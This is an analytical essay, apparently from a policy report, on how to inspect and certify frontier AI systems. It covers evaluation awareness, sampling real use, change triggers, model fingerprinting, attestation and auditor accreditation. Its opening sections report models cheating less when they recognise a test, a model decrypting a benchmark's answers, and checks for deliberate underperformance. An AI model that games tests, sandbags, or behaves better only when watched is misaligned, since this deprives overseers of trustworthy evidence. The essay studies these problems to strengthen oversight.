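A model that recognises a test is not a problem for an inspector if it behaves as it would outside the test. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, and the rate of covert acts fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised the tests, and according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be limited to situations the models recognise as tests.

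A small experiment from November 2026 found a bigger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%, so it behaved more consistently but cheated more often both with and without the line. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in real use may also differ from 34%, since the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

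Awareness of being tested can also have little effect, or make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a model may fail partly because it has wrongly guessed what the examiner wants.

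Tests of ability have the same weakness. A model that underperforms on purpose will look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic looked for this in 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's biology and hacking tests and found no sign that it had affected the results, though the check was light and relied on another model's ratings. Awareness of being tested can also inflate a score. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model in some cases recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers (Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026)).

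An inspector can't correct for all this by adjusting every score by the same amount, because the error can make a score too high or too low and varies from one model to the next.

### What a certificate can still claim

Suppose an inspector runs 2,995 trials without a failure, which would normally show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of those trials as tests, and might behave differently when it doesn't recognise one, only about 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Those trials show only that its failure rate in that situation is below about 1 in 100. If the model recognised every trial, the results put no limit on its failure rate in real use. The inspector also can't be sure which trials to discard, because the model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it has recognised a test.

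In the worked example on hacking, the model's awareness that it is being inspected makes no difference to the requirements on containment and permissions, which the inspector checks directly. But it could determine whether the model appears to meet the requirement that it not *try* to use an unauthorised system. A certificate should therefore rest as far as possible on things the model can't influence, and identify which findings come from tests of behaviour. It can state that the model made no such attempt in 300 simulated tasks, but should not conclude from this that the model does not make such attempts.

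Sometimes the inspector should decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research did so in early 2026 after testing Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. Under a code that puts the burden of proof on the developer, that outcome would count as "not shown".

### Sampling real use

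Looking at what users actually ask and how the model answers is the equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. OpenAI does something close to this before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. It uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and publishes only totals.

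When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label these replayed conversations, it labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. OpenAI also used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and registered the predictions before release. Across several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

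The method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, such behavior could still occur almost 50 times a day. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model can do more. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, similarly objects that sampling in general "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen" (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Inspectors will still need tests designed to provoke behavior such as help with a pathogen or an attempted break-in.

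Outsiders also can't see real conversations, which are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions of failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. OpenAI could also check the predictions against its own records, which an outsider can't do.

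An inspector working inside the company could use the better data without taking it away. The inspector would choose the dates and the sampling rule, watch the replay run on the company's computers, and leave with only the counts. They would also need to check that nobody had removed awkward conversations beforehand.

### Realistic tests and unannounced visits

When real use is too rare or too dangerous to rely on, the inspector can still make the test resemble real use. OpenAI tried this with 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. It had another model imitate the tools' responses so that the agent under test couldn't damage live systems. At first a judge could easily pick out the simulated sessions. After OpenAI gave that model the original files and a database of past responses, the judge did barely better than chance.

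That kind of realism needs a lot of private data. Anthropic admits that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and it starts only a few audit sessions from real work because using more could make the audit too specific to one situation. Li and colleagues' software lets an inspector check which tests a model recognises before relying on them, but newer models are better at recognising tests, so a test that goes unrecognised today may need replacing next year. Since Hsu and Arnesen found that the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the fact that it is a test, the inspector should hide the purpose at least as carefully as the fact.

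Unannounced visits give a company less chance to prepare. An inspector who arrives without notice can see whether the monitoring is running and whether staff respond to an alert on an ordinary day. The inspector can also buy access as an anonymous customer, much as American certifiers buy radio transmitters in shops, and compare the answers with those from the version the developer supplied. Anonymity may also affect the model's answers, because Transluce found that models were, on average, slightly more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees.

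The hospital study suggests that being watched changes behavior even when the inspection is a surprise, although inspection can still do some lasting good. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, counted 15 studies in which accreditation improved patients' outcomes and five in which it did not. In several of these studies, patients died less often in hospitals that complied closely with the standards, but well-run hospitals may also find it easier to comply. Nobody has published a comparable study of unannounced visits to AI developers.

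### Looking inside the model

If a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use, a researcher may be able to suppress that distinction to see what changes. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then got it to behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. This is the closest thing yet to switching off a model's different behavior in tests, and an inspector could use it to check whether a good score depends on the model's awareness that it is being tested.

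But Hua's team knew what to look for because they had put it in the model. In an ordinary model, the adjustment might miss some of the awareness or disturb something else, and a change in behaviour wouldn't by itself show which had happened. Translations of internal activity into text can also be wrong. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

### Reporting awareness beside the score

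Li and colleagues want developers to publish awareness scores next to safety test results. This would take little effort and would let readers discount a good result from a test that every model recognises as a test. OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to explain how testers checked for things that could make a result invalid.

An inspection report should show how much awareness of being tested changes a system's behaviour, and in which direction, as well as how often. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives the share of transcripts affected by awareness but hardly any estimate of the size or direction of the change. A reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts doesn't know whether the model behaves better or worse in real use than in the test. The inspector should therefore also run a paired test, using the same tasks with stronger and weaker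 signs of a test, and publish both scores.

Developers shouldn't have to meet a target for a low awareness rate. Steinhardt says that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, and that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible". A developer under pressure to reduce the rate could produce a model that recognises just as many tests but no longer writes about them, which would leave the inspector worse off. It would be better to limit the gap between the paired scores, for example to two percentage points, and use the awareness rate to judge how far to trust those scores.

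## Keeping a verdict valid after release

Even an accurate score applies only to the system the inspector tested. That system consists of weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), tools and filters, and the software that runs them. A developer can change any of these in an afternoon, and users may never notice.

A certificate therefore has to name the parts it covers and the changes that would invalidate it. Outsiders also need a way to find out whether such a change has happened, which is harder to provide.

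### Which changes should trigger a new inspection

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of these changes materially. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval must apply to amend it. But unlike financial auditors, AI auditors have no agreed thresholds for what counts as material.

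Until they do, a code could start with this list:

- new weights, whether from retraining, fine-tuning or compression to save memory
- a new system prompt, if it affects anything in the requirements
- a new tool, permission or form of memory
- a replaced or loosened filter or monitor
- a larger budget for reasoning or repeated attempts
- a new group of users, or a use that the inspector didn't consider
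- a serious incident, or a newly published attack that the original tests left out
- a change in who approves releases or responds to incidents

A change to the reasoning budget is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that repeated sampling and longer reasoning can make an unchanged model more capable. A newly published attack weakens the evidence that the safeguards work, even though the system hasn't changed.

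Small changes can also add up. If a developer revises its system prompt ten times and compares each version only with the one before, the changes may never trigger a new inspection. The developer should compare each new version with the one the inspector tested.

### Fixed intervals, event triggers and continuous checks

Fixed intervals, such as the quarterly retests under AIUC-1, are the easiest to budget for. However, a harmful change made at a random time will be in use for an average of six weeks before the next quarterly inspection, or six months before the next annual one. A developer that knows the inspection date can also wait until just after it to make a risky change.

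Event triggers shorten the delay, but they are expensive if every change leads to a full audit. Auditing 24 changes a year at $300,000 each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lightest audit, would cost $7.2 million. A trigger should therefore lead to a retest of only the requirements the change could affect. The developer also has an incentive to call a change minor, so the inspector should see a log of all changes, including those the developer didn't report.

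Continuous checks are automated and can detect a change within minutes. Each check costs little to run, but false alarms take up staff time. With 500 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone has to investigate about five false alarms every day. The inspector also needs a permanent connection to the developer's systems. Automated checks cannot detect whether managers still take release reviews seriously.

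Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks, according to how fast things change. They would thoroughly assess governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, conduct a review after each training run, release or serious incident, and continuously monitor configuration and the model's behaviour through the API. This is probably the best arrangement, because a full weekly audit would waste money on policies that rarely change, while an annual audit would miss most changes to filters.

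### A worked example

Suppose an inspector certifies a coding assistant in January against the jailbreak requirement and the six requirements on hacking. The developer leaves the weights unchanged, but adds a web browsing tool in March and replaces the filter in April because the old one blocked too many legitimate questions about security.

| Requirement | After the new tool in March | After the new filter in April |
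|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Retest, including attacks hidden in web pages | Retest in full, with the browsing tool switched on |
| Containment | Retest any test environment that includes the tool | January and March evidence stands |
| Logging | Plant actions that use the tool and look for them in the logs | Evidence stands |
| Permissions | Check which passwords and keys the tool can use | Evidence stands |
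| Behaviour in tests | Repeat the simulated tasks with the tool | Evidence stands if the filter screens only users' requests and the answers they see |
| Incident response | Run one extra drill that involves the tool | Evidence stands |
| Remediation | Replay past incidents with the tool available | Replay any incident whose fix relied on the old filter |

After the March change, the inspector also has to repeat any test of what the model can do without safeguards, because browsing may help the model with a dangerous task. The April change doesn't affect that test, because the inspector runs it with the filter off.

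The April retest would be much smaller if the developer had added a second filter and left the first one running. The first filter would still block everything it blocked in March, so the March result would remain an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. Replacing the filter removes that guarantee, even if the new one is better on average.

Replacing a model's weights would invalidate nearly all the evidence about its behaviour, but evidence that the test environment is sealed would still hold. The developer should tell the inspector about each change before it goes live. Otherwise, until the retest is finished, the certificate will describe a system that customers can no longer use.

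### Fingerprints and signed logs

An inspector may not hear about a change. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the commercial services that claimed to run particular Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Some of these deviations may have been harmless, but they show that a model's name is poor evidence of what is running.

The simplest check is a cryptographic *hash*, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The inspector calculates the hash of the weights in January, prints it in the certificate and repeats the calculation later to check that the weights haven't changed. This takes little time. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) needed about 27 seconds to hash a model with 8 billion parameters and one exchange with it.

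A matching hash shows that the file is the same, but not that the company uses it to answer customers. The weights are also only part of the system. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a combined record that covers the weights, the serving software, the settings for choosing words, and the policies for filtering and steering answers. A certificate for an agent should also cover the system prompt and the list of tools.

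The same proposal includes a signed log of changes. Each entry can contain the hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete or alter an old entry without breaking the chain. An inspector could see from the log that the filter changed on 14 April, for example, and the developer couldn't later claim that it changed in May. But the developer could still write a false entry.

Outsiders can also check for a substitute model by asking it questions. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. In simulations where a reseller used a substitute for only some answers, it caught 95% of cases once the substitute supplied 15% of the answers.

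These tests are good at catching a reseller that charges for an expensive model and supplies a cheap one. They are much worse at spotting a slightly retrained model or a new filter, because closely related models can behave almost identically, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes. An honest provider may also run the right model in a way that changes its answers slightly. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares the answers with those from a range of legitimate set-ups.

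An inspector who holds the model's weights can use a stronger check, *TOPLOC*. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with the answer, and the inspector recalculates the fingerprint to see whether the two match. In experiments, this method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets the inspector check which software is running without relying on the company's word. The software runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. The inspector sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the hash, using a key that no software can extract. The inspector checks the signature with the chipmaker and compares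 the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old answer.

Confidential computing used to slow models down considerably. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays of about 21% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 27–30% for one with 30 billion. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a model with 229 billion parameters lost only about 1.5% of its speed on four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and 3% on eight. Standard software that had not been tuned for confidential computing lost 30–40%, and training lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in reporting low figures. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

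Signing every answer separately takes longer. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash the whole model first. Over a longer conversation, the same work added only about 13% to the time.

The inspector still has to trust the chipmakers. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing) from their security analysis. Cloud customers use this technology to protect their data from the company that owns the machines. The exclusion matters more for an inspection than for most commercial uses, because the company that owns or controls the machines may be under suspicion and has plenty of time alone with them. Ansari rates no mechanism in his survey as adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

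Ordinary mistakes have already led to breaches at two companies that sell attested AI services, which Miller (2026) describes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. At Phala, the breached server was running in a mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the main flaw was in SGLang, an open-source program that the company uses to run its models. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let an attacker reach SGLang from outside and run malicious code between 6 and 8 November. Outside reviewers had checked every version of the system since July and noticed that SGLang's controls needed no password, but they missed both flaws. Attestation can show that a machine loaded the approved software, but someone competent still has to review that software.

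### Audits inside secure hardware

The same hardware can run the inspection itself, which helps when the developer won't hand over its weights and the inspector won't hand over the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this:

1. The inspector and a regulator agree on the test software and the questions.
2. A protected machine starts up, creates an encryption key and proves through attestation that it is running the approved software.
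3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the inspector sends the encrypted test. Only the protected machine can decrypt them.
4. The machine runs the test and releases a single score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another protected machine checks the model's hash against the log and signs a record with each answer.

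The last step connects the January verdict to the product in use in April. If the developer has changed the weights, the hash won't match and the machine won't load them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's hardware with Llama-3.1 8B. The machine had no graphics chip, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. At that speed, 2,995 answers of 300 tokens each would take more than five days instead of about 75 minutes. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for an ordinary processor without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expected secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Chantasantitam and colleagues have since run attested benchmarks on such chips with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Attestation added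 at most about 13% to the confidential machine's running time.

The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The procedure can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they are equally safe, so an inspector should test the version that customers use.

Both sides must trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions. The method suits only tests that a computer can run from start to finish, so it can't replace staff interviews or a skilled attacker who changes tactics.

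### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. After the model answers a prompt, the developer's software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights give that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer can't produce a valid proof by running a different model.

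The difficulty is how much computing this takes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. A proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

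In November, Anthropic released a much faster system called FlashProve. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The company Attestable has announced 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze notes in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that, as of 12 August, outsiders could not rerun its benchmarks.

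An inspector can check a random sample of answers, since an overhead of 95 times is far too high to prove every one. Suppose the developer records a hash of each answer when sending it, and the inspector later picks one in 1,000 at random and asks for proofs. The average computation per answer would rise by less than 10%. If the developer had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

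*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that takes less computation, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a small part of it. The inspector can check that part in about 12 milliseconds, but a single check can miss tampering elsewhere.

Even a full proof covers only the calculation written into it. If the proof leaves out the filter, the developer can remove the filter and still produce valid proofs. The inspector must also trust the proof software and the cryptography behind it.

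### What is in use now

| Method | Status in December 2026 | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed logs | Routine in computing; a log that covers prompts, filters and policies is a proposal | That the company runs what it recorded |
| Tests of a model's answers | Research methods, some tested on commercial services | That the provider doesn't recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model |
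| Remote attestation | On sale from smaller providers; in testing at OpenAI | The chipmakers, the approved software and whoever guards the machines |
| Audits inside secure hardware | Prototypes, with models of up to 8 billion parameters | The same, and the choice of tests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes, with models of up to 400 billion parameters | The cryptography and the proof software |

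Companies sell attestation mainly as a way to protect privacy. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer it, and Cohere added it to its Model Vault service in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. A safety inspector could use the same equipment to confirm which model and filters are running.

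The largest providers are further behind. When Ansari reviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September, none offered zero-knowledge proofs or attested API answers. Anthropic and Google sign their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it later, but outsiders can't use those signatures to verify which model produced an answer. Ansari thinks attested services could be ready within two to three years, because the hardware exists and the obstacle is which products the companies choose to offer. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing one.

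Another proposal would control where a certified model can run. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

### Why proving identity doesn't prove safety

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that secure hardware runs dangerous software as faithfully as safe software. If the January inspection missed a way to make the assistant write malware, a perfect fingerprint match in April proves only that customers have the same flawed assistant. If the model behaved well only because it detected the test, its fingerprint will still match when it misbehaves.

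A failed match may mean only that the developer corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt, so it should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic finding against the developer. An unchanged system can also become less safe when a customer gives it access to a hospital's records or someone publishes a new jailbreak. An inspector can use these methods to decide whether old evidence still applies to the system in use, but has to judge separately whether that evidence was ever good enough.

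## Accrediting the inspectors

A signed log is of little use to an inspector who can't recognize a suspicious entry. Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to hire external auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, would benefit from an accreditation requirement for auditors, but she is right about the gap. A developer could apparently satisfy the accord by hiring METR, a large accounting firm or a new consultancy, though their assessments could differ greatly in quality.

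### Accreditation bodies and their peers

Most countries have a recognised accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. An inspection or certification firm applies for accreditation in a particular activity, and the accreditation covers only that activity. A laboratory accredited to measure leakage current in coffee pots would need separate accreditation to test chatbots.

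Laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers each have to meet their own standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series. India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, has published the form it uses for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The certifier lists the document that covers each clause of the rules, and the board's assessors record whether the certifier complies and add comments. Documents don't prove that a firm can do the work, so accreditors also watch the firm's auditors examine a real client, which they call a *witness audit*.

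Accreditors check one another in much the same way. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies examines an accreditor's files and accompanies its assessors on visits. If the accreditor passes, the other accreditors in the system treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own, so a Japanese customer can rely on a certificate from a firm that RvA accredited. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated now runs this system, which it took over from the International Accreditation Forum and ILAC, the equivalent organisation for laboratories and inspection bodies. The recognition agreements cover only certain standards, so a customer abroad should check that they cover AI management systems.

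Peer review can show that accreditors in different countries apply the same rules. It can't make up for rules that demand too little.

### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, contains the extra rules for AI. According to ISO (2025), accreditation bodies and peer assessors can use it to assess whether a certifier's staff and procedures meet minimum requirements. It applies only to firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

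An auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. Within the past five years, the auditor must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in at least three such audits. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning, software development and risk management, and be able to trace a harmful incident back to the relevant part of the client's management system.

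A team leader would normally have trained under someone who had already conducted three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done so when the standard came out, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can count instead. Someone could therefore apparently lead an audit of a company's AI management without having taken part in one before, until as late as the end of 2027. This was probably unavoidable, but a customer should ask which kind of audit experience the leader has.

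These qualifications suit checking whether a company follows its own procedures. They don't include experience of red teaming, drawing out a model's abilities or noticing when a model has recognised that it is being tested. An auditor could meet all of them and still be unable to judge the quality of a jailbreak test.

A certifier can undercut its competitors by spending less time with each client, so it must use an annex to the standard to calculate the length of each audit. It may divide the total among its team but may not reduce it. Before the audit, it must also ask whether the client is withholding anything confidential, such as source code. If the team can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access.

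A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment". It can teach a public course and point out that something needs improvement, but it can't recommend a specific solution. Otherwise, a firm that had designed a filter would be judging its own work when it inspected that filter.

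ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' revenue. This could make it very hard for a small non-profit, even one whose staff understand the models well, to certify a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue.

### Who has accreditation so far

In November 2025, nearly two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the British standards organisation BSI announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify against the standard (BSI, 2025). BSI already had accreditation from RvA and was also seeking designation as a notified body under the EU's AI Act. In the same announcement, it warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI competes with those firms, but the warning is fair because they can also issue certificates.

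At least one other certifier was accredited before BSI. It issued Anthropic's certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so its accreditor had to judge the certifier's competence in AI without the finished standard.

Auditors of AI agents can also get accredited through a private scheme. Sensiba has announced that it holds provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1 and that full accreditation will follow once it completes a witness audit.

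All these accreditations cover management systems or agents. A firm could hold every one and still have no recognised competence to assess whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether a developer had followed its safety framework.

### California and Virginia

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. SB 813 deals with *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that the state will designate as having expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors.

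SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, application requirements, and procedures for suspending a designation. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so that could happen later.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control. Grounds for losing the designation include misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets. But the law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO.

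AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors, not developers. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This means an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks only the promises in the White House accord probably would not need to register.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by filing its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a procedure that lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims of accuracy. It must assign a team with the necessary skills, but registration does not test those skills, and the auditor itself judges whether the team has them unless someone complains. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors and adopt further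 professional standards, so the register could become more demanding. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

The rules on independence are more specific. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company within the past 12 months. Licensed accountants satisfy all of these rules, including the one on competence, by following their own profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The board knows conflicts of interest well, but it's hard to see how it would judge whether an auditor had tested a jailbreak filter properly.

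AB 1405 is also in tension with ISO/IEC 42006 over advice to clients. A Californian auditor's report must describe, "if appropriate", measures that would fix each deficiency, but an accredited certifier may not recommend specific solutions to its certification clients. A firm that did both jobs for the same developer would have to rely on "if appropriate" to leave those measures out of its audit report.

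Virginia has moved more slowly, with a law that directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The governor approved the law, HB 797, on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California laws, expects a bill in early 2027.

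### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most demanding licence, but Congress hasn't passed it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill has two kinds of outside check. A *large* frontier developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but wouldn't need a licence. A *very large* developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework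 and safeguards were good enough, which is harder than judging whether the company had followed them.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, but only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore need some way to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and the qualifications in ISO/IEC 42006 do not cover such judgments.

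The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. Obsolete methods would also be a reason for revocation. Inspectors should be held responsible for what they miss, but this rule also gives them a reason to report every conceivable weakness. If an IVO lists 200 deficiencies and one of them later causes a disaster, it may keep its licence even though nobody could have told from the report which one mattered. The regulations should therefore require IVOs to rank their findings.

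Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the bill would also stop states from imposing new audit and independent verification duties on developers. That provision is aimed at laws such as Illinois's SB 315. Its effect on AB 1405 is less clear, because AB 1405 regulates auditors.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | What an inspector must show |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | In use | Experience, training, impartiality and performance in a witnessed audit |
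| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Expertise, sound methods and independence, in terms the agency has yet to define |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Registration details and a written procedure |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study of licensing | Nothing yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; in a House committee in September | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan |

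### Who should do the accrediting

The software industry's main trade association opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August. Business Software Alliance (2026) argues that a state scheme is premature because California hasn't decided which uses of AI need outside audits, and should do so before deciding who may perform them. It adds that audit methods are still developing, so an early designation might favour the wrong ones. The alliance also fears that California's criteria will diverge from international standards, and it wants the state to build on existing accreditation instead.

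Its best point is that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. An official designation could therefore make a weak inspector look competent. The enacted law leaves these requirements to the agency.

The argument about timing has weakened since August, because six developers are due to hire auditors this month and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If nobody sets qualifications in the meantime, the developers will decide who is competent to inspect them. Fragmentation would be a real problem, but there is currently no international standard for inspectors of frontier models that California could diverge from. The Business Software Alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which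 inspectors might examine, and the accounting firm EY, which could sell inspections.

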